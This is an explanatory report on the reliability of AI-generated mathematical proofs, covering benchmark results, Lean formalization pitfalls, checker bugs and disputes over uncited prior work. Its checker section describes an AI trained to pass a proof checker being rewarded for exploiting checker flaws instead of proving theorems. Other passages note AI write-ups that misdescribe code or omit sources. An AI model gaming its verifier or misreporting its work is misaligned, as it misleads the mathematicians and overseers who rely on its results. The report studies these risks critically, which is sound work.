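Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, doubts that the unsolved problems were necessarily harder than the others. She thinks their subject matter and methods were further from published work, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's coverage. Problem 2 fits this explanation, since three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. If she is right, AI proofs will be least reliable where referees have the least literature to compare them with.

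The organisers do not report how long individual errors took to find. Each of the 39 answers received two or three reviews, or 78 to 117 in total, so thirty referees working for two days could have spent an average of half to three-quarters of a working day on each review. Some problems needed longer. In ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, one step relied on a supposed fact that isn't in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on it and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. One reviewer estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10.

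Even a flawed proof can be useful to someone who knows the field. In *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval*, de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) report that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 gave them a "largely incorrect execution" of a strategy for proving a lemma they needed. They recognised that the strategy was sound, corrected the details, and had a formally checked proof in less than 72 hours. Someone without their background could have rejected the strategy along with the flawed proof, or accepted both.

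First Proof shows how often AI proofs fail when specialists look for faults, but not how often an ordinary referee would accept a wrong proof. The specialists knew that every answer came from an AI system, and no human proofs were mixed in for comparison. Journal referees may be less suspicious, and they often work alone.

### The third batch, October 2026

First Proof (2026) announced the results for another ten problems on 14 October. The human proofs could now be up to twelve pages long, and thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the answers. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, including GPT-6 Astra given a single prompt, a new version of ProofCouncil built mainly on that model, and Siege, an Anthropic harness that used Claude Opus 5.5.

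The reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. A system that submitted nothing received zero. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score only if the proof was more likely to be right than wrong. Withholding a doubtful proof also saved the reviewers from reading it.

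ProofCouncil answered nine problems correctly, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Siege submitted only five answers, so its success rate among the proofs that reviewers read was three in five. Every problem had at least one correct answer. Across all the systems, 23 of 45 submitted proofs were correct (51%). Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, made major errors in all ten of its answers. Without it, the rate is 23 of 35 (66%).

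Harnesses did not always help. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than the model did from a single prompt. The writing also remained weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

### AI systems as proof checkers

Since specialists are scarce, researchers are testing whether AI systems can find the errors instead, with some encouraging results. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in geometry proofs by Anthropic's Opus model, and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had marked a correct proof as incomplete because it omitted a case that a longer human proof covered but the statement did not require. These figures do not measure how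 many errors the judge missed.

Missed errors are the greater danger for a mathematician who treats a clean AI review as confirmation. Liu describes a number theory draft that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed over twelve rounds without finding a mistake. OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent flags possible errors and another checks whether they are real, then found one. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, it also found mistakes that the company's internal model had overlooked. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose these cases to illustrate what it can do, so they don't show how often it succeeds in general, but they do show that several strong models can all accept a proof that contains an error.

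The preprints came from a collection of 372 results that OpenAI released in early October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that needed repairs within four days of the release. It describes repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. The seventeen cases are a minimum, because few specialists could have read much of the collection by then.

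The reports from First Proof's second batch are now used to test automatic checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) selected sixteen of the proofs, thirteen flawed and three correct. A checker that rejected every proof would score 81% on this set, so overall accuracy means little unless the results for correct proofs are reported separately. With only three correct proofs, even those results would be very imprecise.

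### Why a high benchmark score is not enough

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems with definite answers that a program can check. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section, and that Epoch declared the section saturated. This is strong evidence that the model can reach correct answers to hard questions, but it doesn't show that the reasoning behind them would satisfy a referee.

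ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 failed because its proof was wrong, but its conclusion was correct, so it would have earned full marks on a test that grades only final answers. On a yes-or-no question, even guessing would succeed half the time.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* instead tests models on 68 open problems, each requiring a formal proof or disproof in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. The gap between 3% and 97.6% mostly reflects the problems' difficulty, since nobody had solved them before. The low score also provides little evidence about convincing errors, because Lean rejects a faulty proof before it can mislead a human reader.

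### Has the danger passed?

In July, Gowers judged that unreliable proofs had become less of a problem than in September 2025. First Proof has no figures from that year, but its last two batches allow a rough check on more recent progress. OpenAI's single-prompt entry rose from five correct answers in June to seven in October, while its total cost fell from $117 to $36. ProofCouncil went from six of nine to nine of ten. First Proof also found that the leading models cited the literature substantially better than before, which supports Gowers's point that models invent less than they did.

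The samples are small, however. If OpenAI's two entries were equally able and gave twelve correct answers across two sets of ten problems, chance alone would split those answers five and seven, or more unevenly, about 65% of the time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, also warns against pooling the batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

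Gowers is probably right that AI proofs have become more reliable, but in October one of the strongest public models still failed on three in ten problems. Each answer cost $3.60, so the model could also produce proofs far faster than specialists could check them. If the error rate fell from 50% to 30% while the number of AI proofs doubled, there would be 20% more wrong proofs.

Gowers's other reason for optimism is formalization, but it helps only when someone does it. Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate.

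## What a computer-checked proof does and does not guarantee

A complete Lean certificate establishes that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, which is most of what First Proof's referees spent their time checking. It does not rule out misformalization, where the formal statement differs in meaning from the intended one. The Leiden Declaration identifies this as the danger in formal proofs but gives no examples. The maintainers of one large collection of formal statements have corrected 291 misformalizations.

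### How Lean checks a proof

A user of Lean first writes down a statement and then proves it. Instead of writing out every inference, most users call tactics, small programs that search for the missing steps and assemble a proof term. This term is an expression that records the whole argument in Lean's logic. The kernel then checks, rule by rule, that the term proves the statement. It applies the same check whether the term came from a careful mathematician, a faulty tactic or a language model making repeated guesses.

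Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives an incorrect proof that 3 is odd in the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. A natural number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k, so the proof must supply a suitable k. The proof on the slide uses k = 2, and Lean rejects it because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, but it would have accepted k = 1.

A proof also depends on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard: statements that imply each other are equal, a proof may pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and elements that a mathematician declares equivalent become equal once grouped together. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements hosted by Google DeepMind, accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond these three. The restriction matters because anyone can add an axiom, including the theorem they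 hope to prove.

Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof, the word "sorry", has a similar effect because it lets a file compile with a gap in it. Someone therefore has to confirm that the theorem doesn't depend on such a gap. Finding the word in the files isn't enough to show that it does. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examines the ten results OpenAI announced on 1 August, notes that files used for comparing statements can contain the placeholder on purpose.

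The kernel's certificate is therefore always relative to particular axioms and definitions.

### How a valid proof can mislead

Some of Lean's basic operations differ from the ones taught at school. Every function in Lean must return a value of the right kind for every input, so subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number. Lean returns 0 when the answer would otherwise be negative. This makes 2 − 3 equal to 0, and (2 − 3) + 3 equal to 3, not 2.

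In Lean, dividing by zero returns zero, so x = 0 satisfies 1/x = 0, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics. Someone who asks for a number at which a complicated fraction equals zero might therefore get a number at which its denominator is zero. Results can also depend on the kind of number used. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of 1/2 × 2, which equals 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, because division of natural numbers discards the remainder.

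None of this makes Lean inconsistent. The theorems are true of the operations as Lean defines them, and experienced users know the conventions. But a reader who doesn't know them may see a minus sign and assume it means the usual subtraction.

Another problem arises when a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other. Any conclusion then follows from them, because there is no case in which the theorem could fail. For example, a theorem might assume an endless sequence of natural numbers, each smaller than the one before. No such sequence exists, because natural numbers can't go below zero. Lean would therefore accept a proof that every such sequence starts with 7 and also a proof that none does.

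Contradictions like this can hide in a definition. One contributor to the *Formal Conjectures* collection tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. But a polynomial such as 1 + x has no x² term, so its x² coefficient in Lean is zero, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been provable. The corrected version applies the requirement only up to the polynomial's highest power.

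### How often translation fails

The 291 corrected misformalizations in the *Formal Conjectures* collection fall into six groups.

| Kind of error | What happens | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The formalizer omits a hypothesis or, for instance, confuses "for all" with "there exists" | 140 |
| Semantic | The formalizer overlooks how Lean defines a number type or operation | 103 |
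| Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that experts would take for granted | 23 |
| Reporting | A later source misquotes the original problem | 15 |
| Syntactic | Brackets or other symbols are in the wrong place | 9 |
| Mathematical | The source itself contains a mistake | 1 |

In 252 cases (87%), the informal problem was accurate and the error arose in translation. Sometimes a single bracket caused the error. Erdős Problem 1054 asks whether a certain ratio has an infinite upper limit. The first formal version put "equals infinity" inside the limit, so Lean took the limit of a sequence of true-or-false claims instead of the ratio.

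These counts don't show how common the errors are. An audit of 100 statements from the collection, covering solved problems and supporting results, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four couldn't be proved, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three risked giving a system credit for more than it had proved. But the collection requires review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, so less carefully reviewed statements could well be worse. Open problems may be worse too, because nobody has a proof to test the wording against.

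### Erdős problems solved in an unintended form

Erdős posed many of the problems that AI systems attempt, and he sometimes stated them unclearly. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Problem 728 had an unintended solution. It asks for natural numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must exceed a given fraction ε of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. If ε is small, you can set b = n. Both products then equal a! × n!, so the first divides the second however large you make a.

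The corrected version also limits how far a + b can exceed n to a larger multiple of log n. If b = n, that excess is a. For large n, a multiple of log n is smaller than εn, so a is too small and the trick fails. Lean would have been right to accept the original solution, but mathematicians would have learned nothing from it about the question Erdős presumably meant.

Problem 918 concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of infinitely many points joined by lines, and how many colours are needed to give joined points different colours. Erdős wanted a graph that needs a very large infinity of colours although its smaller subgraphs do not. In 1968, Erdős and András Hajnal required each subgraph of a certain infinite size to need *at most* as many colours as there are natural numbers. A paper by Erdős the next year left out "at most", so each of these subgraphs had to need exactly that many.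 Commenters on Bloom's website pointed out that no graph can meet this condition, because a subgraph with no lines needs only one colour. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof then found a trivial solution even when subgraphs had to keep all the lines between their points, and the formalizers restored the 1968 wording.

The best-known case is Problem 124. In November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, the system Gowers later used for formalization, had proved it in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Less than three hours later, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question it answered, in two obscure collections of 1997. But a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder version, which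 the proof did not appear to address. Bloom judged the solved version to be at the level of a mathematics competition, and speculated that Erdős might have meant to repeat the harder one. The formal statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof didn't need.

Misformalized statements turn up disproportionately among AI successes because errors can make hard problems easy. *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the proofs and disproofs that automated provers find in its collection mainly reveals misformalizations. Suppose that 30 problems on a list of 1,000 are trivial by mistake, and that a system solves all of them and 3% of the others. It would have about 59 successes, 30 of them spurious, even though 97% of the statements were sound. Anyone who announces a solved problem therefore needs to check its formal statement more carefully than the overall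 error rate would suggest.

### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds in finite time. The official statement lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them solves the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven problems.

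Alternatives A and B are the claims that every smooth flow stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. In A the fluid fills all of space, and in B its motion is periodic in space. C and D are the claims that, in these same two settings, some smooth starting flow does not stay smooth under some smooth outside force, which may or may not be zero.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D that used an outside force. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the proof's Lean statement came from the existing collection, with only technical changes, such as to notation and imports. OpenAI therefore did not choose a wording to suit its proof, and the result settles the official problem.

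Many mathematicians, however, wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up when nothing pushes it. The September proof left that open, because C and D can be true even if every unforced flow stays smooth. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that unforced flows can blow up too, which also has a computer-checkable version, as Tao reported that month. Theirs is the stronger result, because zero counts as a smooth force but a blow-up that needs a force says nothing about flows without one. (Credit for the September proof is in dispute.)

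The formal statement matched the official one, so this wasn't a misformalization. But the official problem differed from the question many people associated with it. A headline announcing that AI had solved Navier–Stokes would have been correct in September but would still have misled many readers.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, separately argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. If they are right, the theorem still holds, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one. But readers can't take the Lean proof as evidence that the written proof is correct, and the written proof is the one they will study and adapt. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a smaller mismatch, in which a paper's version of an estimate requires four additional derivatives and the formal result it cites uses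 five.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful automatic formalization is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks for a way to determine whether any given computer program eventually stops. No program can do this for every case. The theorem rules out a program that correctly translates all mathematical texts, but it doesn't prevent specialists from confirming a particular translation, just as programmers can often prove that a particular program stops.

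### Errors in the checker

Lean's kernel is itself a program and has had bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no gaps but exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

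Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true and that implies every other statement. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour, according to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

One defence is to run a second checker that other programmers wrote independently. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes one, written in a different programming language from Lean's own kernel. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2, nanoda did not have the July bug. But Kumar also demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. A second checker is therefore better protection against accidents than against someone trying to fool both.

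The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, released in September, list three more bugs that allowed a proof of "False". OpenAI's internal models found all three. Nanoda caught the exploits for one bug but accepted the bogus proof for another. The third required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and affected only checkers built on Lean's own runtime software.

Exploiting any of the three bugs takes deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician's ordinary mistakes are very unlikely to get past a checker this way. An AI system trained to pass a checker is a greater worry, because training could reward it for finding a flaw in the checker instead of a proof. Boldt notes that models have already found such bugs, but still considers a formal proof much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar informal one. That seems right, particularly if several checkers accept the proof.

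### Checking the statement

The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows what a thorough check involves. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for human readers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

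The communities certified the proof using four criteria that Buzzard had published about a week earlier. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Alpöge had claimed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions, but the certificate is for the original hypothesis. These checks do not settle whether a proof that nobody can yet explain is complete.

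This check was so quick partly because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The statement, which takes a few lines, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign it a value.

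Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems and over 750 contributors, according to de Moura. A wrong definition there is likely to be discovered when somebody tries to prove a familiar fact with it and fails. Newer definitions have had less use, so the *Formal Conjectures* project asks contributors to test them with simple theorems. Such tests and other supporting results make up 36% of its statements. A test showing that 1 + x has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition immediately. Mathlib also lacks the definitions needed to state some problems. In November 2025, Buzzard noted that it had no definition of either quantity equated by the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem.

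Another safeguard is to fix the formal statement before anyone writes the proof. In July 2026, for example, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps, and a formal proof later confirmed it using a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a workflow in which two reviewers other than the author approve each statement before anyone writes its proof, so the author can't quietly weaken the theorem when the proof turns out to be difficult.

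Most results receive less attention than the Riemann hypothesis did. For these, the organisation that develops Lean and the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics set up a public registry of formal proofs, which opened in August 2026. Tao announced it in *Palomar* (2026) and is on its scientific advisory board, along with Venkatesh and Bryna Kra, one of the Declaration's authors.

A submission to Palomar has three main parts: a short file with the formal statement, a proof of any length, and a description in ordinary language. A tool called Comparator first checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement in the short file and uses only permitted axioms. A language model then judges whether the description matches that statement. The short file can have at most 1,000 lines, and Palomar asks authors to explain every definition in it. The registry also flags statements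 that rely on certain newer libraries. One of these is Tau Ceti, a library built by AI agents, where AI-written definitions are considered untrusted until they have survived hostile review and supported later results.

With the Palomar registry, a reader no longer has to search thousands of files to find out what the author proved. But misformalizations slip in at the comparison with ordinary language, and for that step Palomar relies on a language model that may give different answers each time. Tao stresses that Palomar is not a journal and that its checks fall well short of human peer review.

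Developers are trying to make these automatic comparisons more reliable. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a "faithfulness judge" that compares the Lean code with the original theorem and translates the code back into prose to check that the two agree. It first deletes any comments, because the AI that wrote them might have described the code inaccurately. The judge should catch many omitted hypotheses but is less likely to catch an unstated convention, because a back-translation of Problem 728's faulty version would have matched the faulty source.

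### How far automatic formalization has reduced the concern

Gowers is right that automatic formalization makes AI proofs easier to trust. In the Riemann case, experts had to judge only a few lines and some well-tested library entries instead of 250,000 pages, and a specialist can do most of that without knowing how the proof works. The Declaration is correct that formal proofs can mislead, but it puts them in the same sentence as plausible informal arguments, which makes the two risks look more alike than they are.

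The remaining risk depends on the kind of result. It is small for a famous conjecture whose statement experts agreed on years ago. It is larger for an obscure problem with an ambiguous source, and probably largest when an AI system writes the definitions, statement and proof of a new theorem, because nobody settled beforehand what the theorem should say. OpenAI's August results were close to this last case. According to the human audit, the company says a model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with a model's help, and the model then formalized the results.

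As Lean code becomes easier to produce, there are also more formal statements to check, which *What Has Actually Been Proved* (2026) describes as a second bottleneck. A person can compare one theorem with its formal version in an afternoon, but OpenAI's October release alone contained hundreds of results, many of them formalized.

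## Cases of published work left uncited

A formal proof can pass every check in Lean without crediting anyone's earlier work. The Leiden Declaration complains that AI systems frequently fail to cite the human work they draw on. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI: a mistaken claim about Erdős problems in October 2025, the unit-distance result of May 2026 and a set of ten results from August 2026. The earlier work was public in all three cases, whereas the Navier–Stokes dispute concerns unpublished work.

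### How a model loses its sources

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine its output. In training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely, repeating this for an enormous number of passages. A mathematics paper therefore makes only small changes to many of these numbers, mixed with the changes from other texts. The model may be able to use a technique from the paper, but it has no record of the technique's source.

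A search engine stores the text of each page with its address, so every result comes with its source. A model that calls a search tool while it works receives both the text and the address, so it can cite the page.

If thousands of papers mention a theorem alongside the people who proved it, training makes a model likely to produce those names whenever the theorem comes up. A technique from the fifth section of a little-read preprint has few such mentions, so a model could plausibly reproduce the technique and omit its authors. When a model writes a reference without searching, it is also only producing likely text, which may explain the invented citations that First Proof's referees found.

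You can search for missing sources after the proof is finished, but you have to know what to look for. This is easy when the earlier paper is about the same problem, but much harder when the idea comes from another field and has a different name there.

### Copying, omission and rediscovery

An author who takes an argument from a paper and presents it as new has copied it. Failing to cite a closely related paper they know about is a lesser fault, since the new argument may be quite different. An author who rediscovers an argument without having seen the earlier work is at most guilty of a poor literature search.

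Copying is easiest to establish from details that the mathematics doesn't dictate. For example, ProofCouncil's adaptation of Richard Schwartz's paper in First Proof even kept the paper's labels, which is hard to explain except as copying. Mathematical similarity is weaker evidence, because people who use the same standard tools on a problem often take the same steps.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood writes that if a person's paper failed to cite closely related work, colleagues would assume its author hadn't known about it, because professional norms require authors to cite their influences. That assumption doesn't work for ChatGPT, which she describes as "in some sense 'familiar'" with all the earlier work. This familiarity doesn't prove copying, however, because a paper can be in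 a model's training data without contributing to a particular proof.

### Erdős problems with answers already in print

In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all open for decades. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder reported that "open" on the website means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

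In the Bloomberg opinion column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Bloom's account doesn't support the quoted claim. GPT-5 supplied the references, as a literature search should, and the original authors lost their credit only when Weil described the results. The episode is good evidence of a careless announcement, but not of a model concealing or losing its sources.

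A case from two months later is closer to the Declaration's complaint. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. He believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved fully autonomously before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now fallen for this twice, and asked the website's users to search the literature more carefully.

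This time the model produced a proof without mentioning the earlier one. It is unclear from the public record whether it rediscovered the result or reconstructed an argument from its training data. The literature search certainly missed the earlier proof, but Barreto corrected the error the same day.

People also overlook earlier solutions. Terence Tao solved Problem 987 without knowing that Erdős had already done so, according to *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a blog post by a mathematician who works on the collection. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and nobody had gathered the problems in one place until Bloom began his list in 2023. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the website changed from open to solved, and some of these had been solved years earlier.

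In January 2026, a team of 24 researchers led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to work systematically through 700 problems that the website listed as open. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others, so the answer was already in print for nine of the thirteen problems they settled (69%). Someone who ran the same experiment without searching the literature could have announced all thirteen results as new. The team reported the earlier solutions as such, however, so the 69% reflects how unreliable the label "open" was and doesn't measure how often AI proofs omit their sources.

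### The mathematics behind the unit-distance result

OpenAI announced its model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture on 20 May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Erdős found a grid in which the number of such pairs grows very slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better: for any fixed positive ε, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arbitrarily large sets of points that exceed this limit for one fixed ε. In the version of the proof that Alon and colleagues wrote out, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough because any positive value refutes the conjecture.

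The argument treats points in the plane as complex numbers. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1, so the aim is to produce many numbers with absolute value 1 and small denominators. Factoring primes produces such numbers. Among numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1, the prime 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. Erdős essentially used more primes to get more of these numbers. The model kept the primes fixed and moved to larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors.

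Mathematicians had already developed most of the tools for the proof. Alon and colleagues write that it relies crucially on ideas that "may, at least in retrospect, be attributed" to Ellenberg and Venkatesh; Golod and Shafarevich; and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

| Earlier work | What its authors showed | How the new proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Golod and Shafarevich (1964) | Some sequences of ever larger number systems go on forever | Provides the systems, which must grow without becoming too spread out |
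| Ellenberg and Venkatesh (2007) | Combinations of small split primes can be compared to produce one number of controlled size | A similar comparison produces many numbers of absolute value 1 |
| Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna (2021) | Infinitely many primes can split completely throughout such a sequence | The model used a weaker version, with finitely many primes |

Wood complained in the same paper that the model's write-up did not properly reference this history. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Wood added that a human who knew the earlier results and did not credit them would be committing "professional malpractice".

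The comparison with Ellenberg and Venkatesh suggests omission rather than copying. Alon and colleagues find the two strategies similar in outline but different in many details. Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one number and cared about the exact size of its denominator, while the new proof needs many numbers and works even when their denominators are large. Using a sequence of ever larger number systems was also new to this problem. Will Sawin, one of the nine authors, explains that any single larger system gives the same leading estimate as Erdős's grid, so mathematicians had little reason to try a sequence of them.

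It is less certain whether the model used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Victor Wang, another of the authors, thinks the model's chain of thought, the working text it generates before answering, probably indicates that it did. But OpenAI published only a rewritten version, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, and Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original output. Readers can't reliably tell from the rewritten text whether the model recalled a particular paper or worked out the step from more general knowledge.

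OpenAI's staff also had an opportunity to add the references. Alon and colleagues note that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the exposition. But the missing literature was in algebraic number theory, and a search for papers on unit distances would probably have missed it.

The correction came quickly because OpenAI had asked outside mathematicians to check the proof and released their companion paper with it. Their paper gives a shorter proof and a page of background on earlier uses of the same number systems in fields such as coding theory and sphere packing. Sawin then improved the bound in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), which cites all three groups. Later authors could therefore find the sources easily, although this depended on nine specialists volunteering to trace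 them.

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the Declaration's authors, nevertheless criticised how the company presented the result. In an interview with the New York Times, excerpted in the blog post *Mathematicians are concerned that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term* (2026), Ochigame said the announcement followed a pattern in which the public gets "a flashy promotional video" while the company keeps secret the information needed to judge the result. According to Ochigame, OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing. The training data matter most for attribution, because without them nobody outside the company can check whether the model was trained on a particular paper.

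### OpenAI's ten advances

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten more results, found by an internal version of its Astra model, in a manuscript of nearly 250 pages. In the announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's effect on mathematics, including the Declaration's signers. It also argued that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, and that claiming human authorship for an entirely AI-generated proof would be misleading.

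That passage is about dividing credit between the model and OpenAI's staff. It doesn't mention mathematicians who wrote earlier papers, whom the Declaration is also meant to protect. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, but the Declaration makes human authors responsible for the citations as well.

Within days, mathematicians objected to the treatment of two of the results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that both used recent ideas without proper citation. The evidence for this is considerably stronger for one result than for the other.

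#### Sphere packing

The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill space, here in very many dimensions. Dmitry Gorbachev and, independently, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies developed a method in which any function that satisfies certain conditions on its sign, and on the sign of its Fourier transform, gives an upper limit on the density. OpenAI's model determined how the best limit from this method behaves as the number of dimensions d grows. It shrinks roughly like 2^(−0.6044d), compared with 2^(−0.5991d) for the previous record, from 1978. In 1,000 dimensions, the new limit is about 40 times lower, ignoring factors that change more slowly.

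Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing a step in the argument. The step uses the Mellin transform, which combines a function's values at each distance r from the origin, weighted by a power of r. After a Mellin transform, the normally complicated Fourier transform amounts to replacing a variable z by d − z and multiplying by a known factor. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026), a statement dated 3 August, Miller says that OpenAI presented the use of this transform on Cohn–Elkies functions as its first new idea. That use had appeared in Section 5 of a preprint that Miller and Cohn posted in 2016.

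Miller was reading OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, an AI model's after-the-fact account of the discoveries. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, the manuscript itself, introduces the formula as standard and cites textbooks for it. Its sphere-packing chapter lists 24 references. Cohn wrote or co-wrote eight of them and Miller two, but the list doesn't include their 2016 preprint.

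This shows that OpenAI failed to cite a closely related argument in a literature it otherwise knew well. It is less clear whether the model copied the step. Miller asks what else could explain the similarity. One possibility is that the formula is a textbook tool for functions that depend only on distance, as these do, so a specialist might use it without having read the preprint. Miller also doesn't dispute that the result as a whole is new, and says it left him "deeply impressed".

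The omission would have been easy to prevent. Miller reports that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 preprint as its first result. An hour later, the first result was OpenAI's new posting.

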